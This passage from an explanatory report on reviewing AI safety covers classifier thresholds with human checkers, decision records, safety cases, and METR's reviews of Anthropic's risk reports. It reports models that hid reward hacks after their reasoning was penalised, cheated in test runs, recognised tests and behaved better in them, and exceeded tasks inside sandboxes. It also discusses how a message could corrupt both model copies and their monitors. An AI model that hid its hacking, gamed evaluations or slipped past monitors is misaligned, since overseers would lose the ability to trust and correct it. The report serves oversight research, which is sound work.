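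The results also show what might happen if a person could overrule the classifier. People blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, including six that the classifier allowed. If the system had stopped a command only when the classifier flagged it and a person rejected it, it would have stopped only the other 137, or 13%. A warning from the classifier would probably make people more careful, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Even so, the coding agent's company can't assume that its engineers catch nearly everything in the queue.

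In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the effect of fatigue on a checker reviewing a set of 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. The checker was perfectly reliable for a set number of approvals, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When fatigue began after 25 approvals, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the checker and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. The simulation shows that more checking can reduce safety, but a company can't use it to decide where to set its threshold, because the result depends on the assumed pattern of fatigue.

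To redo the coding agent's calculation, an outsider needs the developer to disclose:

- the number of commands a day, the estimated number of destructive ones, and the basis for that estimate
- the catch rate and false-alarm rate at every threshold the developer considered, with the number of test commands behind each figure
- who labelled the test commands as dangerous or harmless
- how many people check the queue, for how long, and how much time each command takes
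- what share of planted dangerous commands those people stop, both early and late in a shift
- what happens to a flagged command if nobody checks it

The labels matter because people can disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. A developer who used only the pragmatic reviewer's labels would report a very different catch rate from one who used only the cautious reviewer's.

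The developer should also mark which figures it measured and which it assumed. Barbacci and colleagues wanted everyone involved to see the assumptions behind each calculation, because an assumption made for one attribute could affect another. For the coding agent, the figure of 20 destructive commands is probably the weakest, because missed commands can't be counted directly.

### Tradeoffs made during training

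Training choices also involve tradeoffs, which a diagram of the finished system doesn't show. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. Google has described a case in which training made this monitoring less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

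Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model's reasoning contained words related to hacking. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention a smaller share of its hacks, although this was a small run and not part of any released model.

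The fall in open discussion could be misleading. If there were 100 hacks at the start, and the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks, silent hacks would have grown from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have concluded that its behaviour was improving.

The amount of training pressure on written reasoning is therefore a tradeoff point. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, found that a small amount could make agents both more capable and better behaved, while too much taught them to hide their intentions. A components view would show the same model, reasoning and monitor in both cases. Only the training view could show how much pressure was applied, and only if the developer knew that the penalty had reached the reasoning.

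Developers don't always know what their training process rewards. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against doing so. It discovered the mistake with a new automated system and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety group Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Reviewers should therefore ask how a developer checks what its training process rewards, because a written policy doesn't show whether anyone followed it.

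How much such an accident matters depends on what else keeps the system safe. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises similar mistakes at Anthropic but notes that the company's risk report relied little on its ability to monitor written reasoning. If a developer relied mainly on such monitoring, the same mistake would undermine much more of its safety case.

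### Other tradeoffs that reviewers will meet

Refusals involve a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. A developer could easily lower the 1.4% success rate that Gray Swan lists for chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra by making the model refuse every question about chemistry. A reviewer also needs the rate at which the same version, with the same filters, refuses legitimate questions. A single score that combines the two rates can't show whether the developer sacrificed safety or usefulness.

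Giving an agent more autonomy saves time but leaves fewer chances to stop it. Asking users to approve every step is slow, and they often stop paying attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. People may examine plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. If users approve only the plan, nobody checks whether each command follows it.

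Developers can also reduce interruptions by letting the agent work without approval inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code's approval requests from this approach, but warns that it works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Even then, the agent may exceed its task. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

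The information in an approval request matters as well as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent take every action without asking. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, someone asked to approve a command that runs a setup script may not know what the script contains. The coding agent's engineers have the same problem with a command that runs a test file.

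Logging trades off against privacy. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. It examined only the accounts of users who had agreed to let it use their data. This protected everyone else's privacy, but people who opt in may do different kinds of work from those who don't. Users had also chosen their own settings, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. A developer that limits its logs for privacy should tell reviewers which users and incidents its evidence leaves out.

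### Architecture decision records

An architecture decision record is a short document that explains one important design choice. Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). According to arc42, each record has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. The status shows whether the decision is proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded by a later one. For a safety review, the record also needs to list the options the developer rejected.

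*Architecture Decision Record*, on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, recommends keeping each record to about a page and linking to supporting material. Teams often store the records alongside the code, where engineers can find them. According to an experience report published by the Agile Alliance, Joe Runde spent two months at IBM "running down people on every communication platform" to learn what the team could build. An outside reviewer with four weeks and limited access to engineers can't gather information that way.

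A record for the coding agent's threshold might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Decision 14: Raise the classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Status | Proposed. The head of production operations has not yet approved it. |
| Context | At 0.8, the queue needs 67 hours of checking a day, but three engineers have 21 hours between them. The classifier holds 1 in 100 harmless commands, and the requirement is fewer than 1 in 200. |
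| Rejected: keep 0.8 and add checkers | Seven more engineers would have to work on the queue full time. |
| Rejected: keep 0.8 and block flagged commands automatically | About 2,000 harmless commands a day would fail, including some urgent repairs. |
| Rejected: remove the workspace's production key | The agent could no longer repair the billing service at night. |
| Decision | Raise the threshold to 0.95 and keep three checkers. |
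| Consequences | Checking takes about 7 hours a day. The classifier misses about four destructive commands a day instead of one. Commands that run a harmful file still pass. |
| Evidence | Tests on 400 labelled dangerous commands and 20,000 harmless ones. The figure of 20 destructive commands a day is an estimate from past incidents. Nobody has measured how many the checkers approve by mistake. |
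| Reconsider if | The agent's model changes, or the workload doubles. |

The rejected options may be the most useful part for an outsider. Removing the production key would prevent the worst harm at any threshold, and the company kept the key only so that the agent could make repairs at night. A reviewer can ask how often the agent has made these repairs, and whether an engineer could grant the key for an hour when needed. The evidence entry also shows that the company never measured its checkers' success rate, and the safer threshold depends on that rate.

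Anthropic's account of its classifier includes some of the same information. Anthropic considered showing the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its tools, but this version did worse on the test of dangerous actions. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to show the classifier the actions and the user's messages, accepting that the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up. But the account gives no figures for the rejected versions, so readers can't judge how close the choice was.

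Decision records are most useful when they link to the rest of the documentation. Hirsch and Raab found that teams usually keep these records separate from their encryption inventories, without systematically linking the two. For the coding agent, Decision 14 should link to the scenarios for planted instructions and interruptions, and the configuration file should link to Decision 14.

### Late reasons and legal risk

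One objection to decision records is that developers may write them after the fact. An engineer may choose a threshold because it worked in a demonstration, then come up with a more respectable reason when a reviewer asks for one. Barbacci and colleagues acknowledge that design decisions often depend on costs, schedules and the staff available. A record written later can easily omit these factors, along with any alternative that now looks better than the chosen design.

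Dates help to detect this. If the company stores its records with the code, a reviewer can compare the date of Decision 14 with the date the threshold changed, and check whether the tests came before either. A late explanation is still useful if it makes claims that someone can check, such as the calculation for the threshold. But it can't establish whether the company seriously considered the alternatives, so reviewers should give little weight to options that first appear in a record written for them.

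The other objection is that candid records create legal risk. If one of the four missed commands destroys a customer's data, the customer's lawyers could use Decision 14 to argue that the company knew this would happen. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to leave out the numbers and rejected options that reviewers need.

A record can also help the company by showing that it considered the danger and had reasons for its choice. Leaving the record out doesn't remove the evidence either, because the threshold, test results and engineers' messages may still exist. But these replies are only partly convincing, because Decision 14 would look bad in court if the company had rejected a much safer option for a small convenience, and a confidentiality agreement with a reviewer may not keep the record out of a lawsuit. Some developers will probably write less than they know. Reviewers can ask for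 the measurements behind a decision even if its written reasons are vague, and report any important choice that has no recorded reasons.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Calculations like these can show the downsides of each option, but they can't determine how much harm is acceptable. Anthropic makes this point about its classifier's 17% miss rate. The classifier is a substantial improvement for someone who lets an agent act without any checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully. Whether 17% is acceptable therefore depends largely on which comparison is chosen.

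Technical results can also contain value judgements that are easy to miss. Turan assumed that letting through the most dangerous kind of action was 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, the best policy, before allowing for fatigue, was to send almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that a lower ratio would have given a different answer. A developer that claims to have found the best threshold should therefore disclose the ratio it used and who chose it.

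A reviewer can sometimes reject an option without making any such judgement. With tired checkers, the coding agent's strict setting allows 8.6 destructive commands a day and takes 21 hours of work, while the looser one allows 5.6 and takes about seven. On those figures, the strict setting is less safe and takes more work. A reviewer can also report that an option breaks a requirement the company has already accepted, without deciding whether the requirement was sensible.

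Otherwise, the reviewer's job is to make sure someone with the right authority decides. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the strict setting with enough alert checkers costs about $2,000 for each extra command it stops. The head of production operations can accept that tradeoff when only the company's own files are at risk. But the calculation leaves out the customers whose billing records the agent could destroy, and nobody asked them to approve Decision 14.

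## The argument that the design is safe enough

Decision 14 gives the reasons for one threshold, but the head of production operations has to judge whether the whole coding agent is safe enough to run. Even many such records aren't enough for that judgment, because none of them explains whether the classifier, the permissions and the human checks are sufficient together. A safety case is meant to explain this.

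### What a safety case contains

A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it has five parts. The claims are statements that could turn out to be false, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from lower claims to a single top claim. Evidence, such as test results or a list of permissions, supports the lowest claims. The assumptions are what the case relies on without trying to prove. The context states which version of the system the case covers, who uses it and for what. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), international standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste all recommend safety cases.

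The coding agent's design description records what the company built, such as the fact that every command goes through the classifier, and its test results record what people observed, such as the classifier missing 5% of dangerous commands. Both documents could be accurate even if the system is too unsafe to run. A safety case sets out the reasoning from these documents to a judgement about safety, so a reviewer who disagrees with the judgement can point to the step that fails.

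AI developers also publish risk reports, which may contain an argument or only list results and give a verdict. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains an argument with eight numbered claims. The third, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four sub-claims about earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the actual training and the alignment tests. Another claim is that the company's list of threats is sufficient, which many safety arguments leave unstated.

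Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies in general do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's chapter does provide structure, but it only partly addresses the rest of this criticism. Several of its claims use phrases such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so two readers could look at the same incident and disagree about whether it refutes them.

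### A short safety case for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's company has improved its design. The classifier now receives whole commands and the files they run. A second model, the release checker, examines new code before the billing service accepts it. In tests, each safeguard missed 1 in 100 harmful releases, meaning new code that would delete billing records. The company's safety case might then look like this:

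| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | When the model proposes a harmful release, the release reaches the billing service at most once in 10,000 times | Claims 1 to 4 |
| Context | The configuration of 1 December, with the classifier's threshold at 0.8, used by the company's own engineers | Configuration file |
| Claim 1 | The agent can delete billing records only by releasing code | Access-key permissions and network rules |
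| Claim 2 | The classifier misses at most 1 in 100 harmful releases | Tests built from the planted-instruction scenario, and the decision to let the classifier read files |
| Claim 3 | The release checker misses at most 1 in 100 harmful releases | The same tests, and the decision to add a second check |
| Claim 4 | The agent cannot alter or avoid either safeguard | Repository permissions, and testers' failed attempts to edit the settings |
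| Assumption | The test releases resemble those that an attacker would cause | None |

The only route to the billing records passes through two safeguards, so the records are lost only if both miss the same release. Multiplying their miss rates, 1 in 100 each, gives 1 in 10,000. The planted-instruction scenario also requires an alert within 60 seconds, which would need its own branch of claims.

### How a reviewer attacks it

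Even if every claim in the table is true, the company's customers could still be harmed. New code might alter the billing records without deleting them, so that customers pay twice. The case covers only deletion, and nobody has tested either safeguard on code that alters amounts. A reviewer can find this kind of gap by checking which losses in the hazard analysis the top claim doesn't cover.

The evidence may also come from another configuration. The tests for Claim 2 used a threshold of 0.8, but Decision 14 would raise it to 0.95. In the earlier comparison, that change made the classifier miss four times as many dangerous commands. If the improved classifier's miss rate rose by the same factor, to 4 in 100, the argument would give 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 10,000. Nothing in the test report would look wrong, because its figures are accurate for the tests that were run.

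The most serious weakness is in the multiplication. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(checker misses, given that the classifier missed).

The last term equals 1 in 100 only if the two failures are independent, meaning that a miss by the classifier makes a miss by the checker no more likely. The company tested each safeguard separately, then assumed independence when it multiplied, without stating that assumption.

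Even if the two models have no contact, their failures may not be independent, because some harmful releases are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 2% of harmful releases are well disguised, and that each safeguard independently misses half of those and none of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 1 in 100 harmful releases overall, as the tests found. But both miss a quarter of the disguised releases, so the combined rate is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times the rate in the top claim. If the two safeguards always missed the same releases, the combined rate would be 1 in 100 and the second safeguard would add nothing.

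The company could test for this by running both safeguards on the same 5,000 harmful releases. The classifier would miss about 50. If the failures were independent, the checker would probably catch all 50 or miss one or two, so 25 misses would refute the argument. Catching all 50 would be less conclusive, because the company could then be 95% confident only that the checker misses fewer than about 6% of what the classifier misses, which puts the combined miss rate below roughly 1 in 1,700. To support 1 in 10,000 directly, the company would need the roughly 30,000 trials calculated earlier, with no release missed by both safeguards.

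A reviewer can often suspect from the design description alone that two safeguards could fail together. A shared starting model or shared training examples, as with the agent's model and the classifier, would be a warning sign. A different kind of safeguard is more likely to fail at different times. For example, the database could reject any request to delete more than a hundred records at once, however the code disguised the request. The safety argument would still need a separate claim about this rule, because somebody might be able to switch it off.

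### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, whose hazard-analysis method appears earlier, is also the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), Leveson argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for signs of safety, and in a complicated system they will find plenty. Hazard analysts look for ways the system could cause harm, so they notice different things. Leveson proposes making the safety case an attempt to show that the system is unsafe.

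The bias may spread to the reviewer. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Ladkin and Rae, 2014), Andrew Rae summarises Leveson as suggesting that a regulator who receives a safety case adopts the mindset of the people who wrote it, when the regulator should act as their adversary.

The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, probably because fuel had escaped during in-flight refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the fire, had missed the key dangers. About 40% of the hazards it listed were still open and another 30% were unclassified, yet the contractor had presented the work as complete. Haddon-Cave also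 found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. The safety case had become a matter of filling in documents to confirm that assumption. *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, an undated article from MIT, quotes the inquiry's phrase for the result, a "culture of paper safety".

An AI developer could easily produce something similar. A team with a launch date has a strong incentive to leave out the claims it can't support, and a 200-page document may discourage anyone from checking.

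Defenders of safety cases answer that the alternatives have the same problem. In the 2014 thread, Peter Ladkin asks why confirmation bias, if it is so serious, doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf without using safety cases. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on the same list, knows companies that present the same equipment to both kinds of regulator and sees no systematic difference in how assessors approach it. These are the impressions of experienced people, Leveson's argument is mostly psychological, and nobody in the exchange offers a count of hazards missed under each system.

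Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some of the criticism because it wrongly assumes that engineers write the case only at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. The Haddon-Cave inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, so that operators could understand them. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that people would not assume the system was safe.

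Two practices deal with the bias more directly. One is to write doubts next to the claims they threaten. Beside Claim 3, the coding agent's company might write, "Both safeguards come from the same starting model and may miss the same releases. We have not yet tested this." Safety engineers call an entry like this a defeater, and it stays open until evidence resolves it. The other practice is to have reviewers write the opposing case. Using the company's own documents, they would make the most convincing case they could for the top claim that the coding agent will damage the billing records. If they fail after a serious attempt, the original case is more believable.

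Recording doubts can also become a formality if a developer lists limitations and then simply repeats its original conclusion. Anthropic's August report has a section on limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review, written by the company's own model, Claude, of the risk assessment. Such a review might catch real errors, but Claude could share the faults that the assessment is supposed to detect, much as the release checker could share the classifier's. Claude's review therefore can't replace a review by outsiders.

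### Safety cases come to AI

Researchers began to adapt safety cases to advanced AI in earnest in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and other organisations published a template for an inability argument about hacking. A developer using it identifies the ways an attacker might use a model, chooses tasks to represent each, and cites the model's failure at those tasks as evidence of inability. In early 2025, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues sketched a safety case based on outside controls, in which one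 team plays a hostile model and tries to get past the safeguards.

These were templates and sketches showing what a full case would need. The inability argument is the simplest of the four kinds and has become outdated the fastest, because it stops working once a model passes the tests. Anthropic's reports show this happening. In 2025, the company's first general claim was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. By February 2026, most of its tests of autonomous ability no longer distinguished between models, and its argument about automated research rested mainly on a staff survey.

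### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since 2025. Its published reviews are a rare record of outsiders testing an AI developer's case claim by claim. For each main claim, METR judges separately whether the reasoning is sound, whether the report gives enough information, and whether METR agrees. Several times, METR has accepted a conclusion while finding that the report failed to establish it.

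The first review concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. It traced nine ways this might happen, such as the models poisoning the training data of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR received, including redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft of an internal review, and samples from the alignment tests.

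METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not directly rewarded or punished the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its main remaining dispute was with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal, or recognising a test, might not be a complex task. It also found that the report never explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and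 nine. The drop slightly understates the changes, because some issues in the published version were new.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and was based on the unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Two of METR's objections closely resemble the attacks on the coding agent's case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. After seeing private details of the training, METR judged that the two models might differ too much for the older one's behaviour to offer much assurance. Anthropic had also argued that its monitors would notice a model trying to spread bad goals through messages to other copies. METR pointed out that a message capable of corrupting the copies might also corrupt the monitors.

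METR doubted the alignment tests too, because the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them. In its own measurements, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though the testing software and the checks for cheating differed. In answer to METR's questions, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments.

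Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions. In a March summary of them, METR (2026) recommended the review of the original. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic wrote before anyone objected.

Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It examined the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR received an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the questions in the staff survey. The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below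 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, each could have believed the chance was 40%.

Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. Five had first given a more worrying answer, and the company had contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, and in the summary of its original review (2026), METR criticises Anthropic for counting this missing response as a no. METR also noted that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could have pushed the results in one direction, although it had no reason to think the pressure had been strong. METR expected the company to correct the count and withdrew its criticism of the count in an updated review.

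METR agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. A reviewer who had to decide before the release would have had no such record and would have been left with the survey. A record without accidents also reassured people about the Nimrod. The record for a new model is far shorter, though METR did at least combine it with direct tests.

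The May review also identified a hazard missing from Anthropic's argument, which dealt with AI that could fully automate research. METR objected that AI could dramatically speed up progress and create the same dangers while people still chose the research direction.

Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its next report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept the rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it. The company also disclosed that one of its safety classifiers had a gap in its coverage for eleven months before anyone noticed, which shows that a claim about a safeguard can be false for a long time without causing a visible failure.

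METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

The review of the section on automated research went much deeper, because it was part of a larger investigation that gave METR extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026)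 explains that Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at observed or expected progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, where the increase is plausibly due to AI.

The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. The company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

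The public sentence may have been true, but it was weak support for the conclusion that Anthropic had not reached the threshold. When an estimate is that close to a limit, a safety argument has to include the probability that the true value is on the other side, and the public version left that out. The uncertainty was still large in the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the review, and Brinsa gives its main result as a speed-up of about 1.9 on a composite of benchmarks, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team settled on about two after considering other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

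Anthropic's public position had also shifted since August. Cotra reports that in a securities filing the same week as METR's review, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. The threshold addresses rapid acceleration without full automation, the hazard METR had found missing from the argument in May.

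## Checking the documents against the real system

METR could tell that Anthropic's public report sounded more certain than the private one only because it had read both. Similarly, reviewers of any system who have a clear design description and a well-argued safety case still need to check whether these match the system people will use. Neither good documents nor deep access to the system is enough on its own.

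### Relying on documents alone

Reviewers can find serious faults by reading documents, as the battlefield review showed. A developer that makes false written statements to a reviewer also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. But documents are enough only if the developer knows how its system behaves, writes down what it knows, and keeps the system consistent with the documents.

Even an honest developer may not know that its documents don't match the real system. Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months. Every view in a design description written during that time would have listed the coverage the company thought it had.

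A developer may also know something and leave it out. Readers of Anthropic's public August report could not tell what it left out about the speed-up. The risk of being caught discourages omissions only if somebody is likely to check.

The system may also have changed since the documents were written. The coding agent's safety case covers the configuration of 1 December. If an engineer raises the classifier's threshold the next morning, as Decision 14 proposes, the case will still describe that configuration accurately but no longer match the system in use.

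### Kinds of access

With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and all its internal calculations. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. These terms describe access to a model, but to check a whole system, reviewers also need access to its logs, the company's internal records, and the people who built it.

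| Access | What the reviewer gets | A question it could answer about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Does the classifier hold this command? |
| Grey-box | Some internal values | How close was the command's score to the threshold? |
| White-box | Weights and all internal calculations | Do the classifier and the release checker rely on the same internal patterns? |
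| Logs | Records of what the system did | Did every command that ran last Tuesday have a score? |
| Internal records | Decision records, test results, incident reports | When did the company learn that the classifier could not read files? |
| Staff | Interviews and written answers | Why did the company keep the production key? |

Researchers use the label "black-box" inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues include word probabilities and written reasoning in a level they describe as black-box, while other researchers count the probabilities as a first step beyond black-box access. A review should therefore list exactly what the reviewers could see.

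A few years ago, the main debate was whether black-box access was enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite two positions from 2024. Cen and Alur argued that black-box access was a necessary minimum, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that it was insufficient for a rigorous audit. At the largest developers, the debate is now about which internal information reviewers receive, how long they have access to it, and what they can publish.

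### Relying on access alone

The case for deep access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is inadequate. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research wants to do this embedded work itself, but none of the three reasons depends on trusting its word.

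Access to the system could replace documents only if everything important were visible there, reviewers had time to find it, and they could recognise a fault. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the coding agent's logs show that it released new code to the billing service at three in the morning. The release could be an urgent repair, which is what the production key is for, or a serious breach. A reviewer can't tell which without a statement of what the agent is supposed to do.

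Some important facts also can't be found by inspecting a running system. The battlefield contractor had never set an availability target, and nobody would have learned that from the radios. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because precise claims are scarce and there are no settled methods for measuring some of the main dangers.

Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment that supports giving reviewers internal records as much as giving them weights. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had teams look for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team with only black-box access did not. Training data counts as an internal record because it records how the developer made the model.

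### How much more access helps

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access directly. They replaced the human auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it to do one audit task at a time. They varied how much of the audited model's internals the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, with size representing the auditor's computing power.

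In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, and making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs and can be estimated from a large enough sample of them.

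To catch a cheating developer, the probe needed to see more than the classifier's final predictions. The developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A probe that saw only the final predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Seeing the numerical score behind each prediction improved its performance, and seeing the classifier's inner layers improved it further. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

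The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Access to a single inner layer raised the score by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

More transcripts could partly make up for a lack of access to the model's inner layers. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no inner layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one inner layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one inner layer. For one of the models, from Mistral, more transcripts could fully make up for the missing layers. If a developer refuses access to internals, a reviewer could therefore reasonably ask for many more transcripts instead. This would not help a reviewer who suspected the developer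 of substituting responses.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on that kind but 0.67 on new kinds, and extra transcripts often lowered the score on new kinds slightly. A reviewer with deep access could build a lie detector that scores well on the lies it was trained on but fails on other kinds.

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and all three concerned a model's behaviour, so none tested whether an auditor could find a missing barrier in a larger system. The researchers did not include documentation among the resources they varied, although they suggest that others could add it. Their results therefore do not show how far documents and access can replace each other. A more direct experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same access to a copy of the coding agent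 with deliberate faults, give only one group the design description, and count the faults each group found in a week.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

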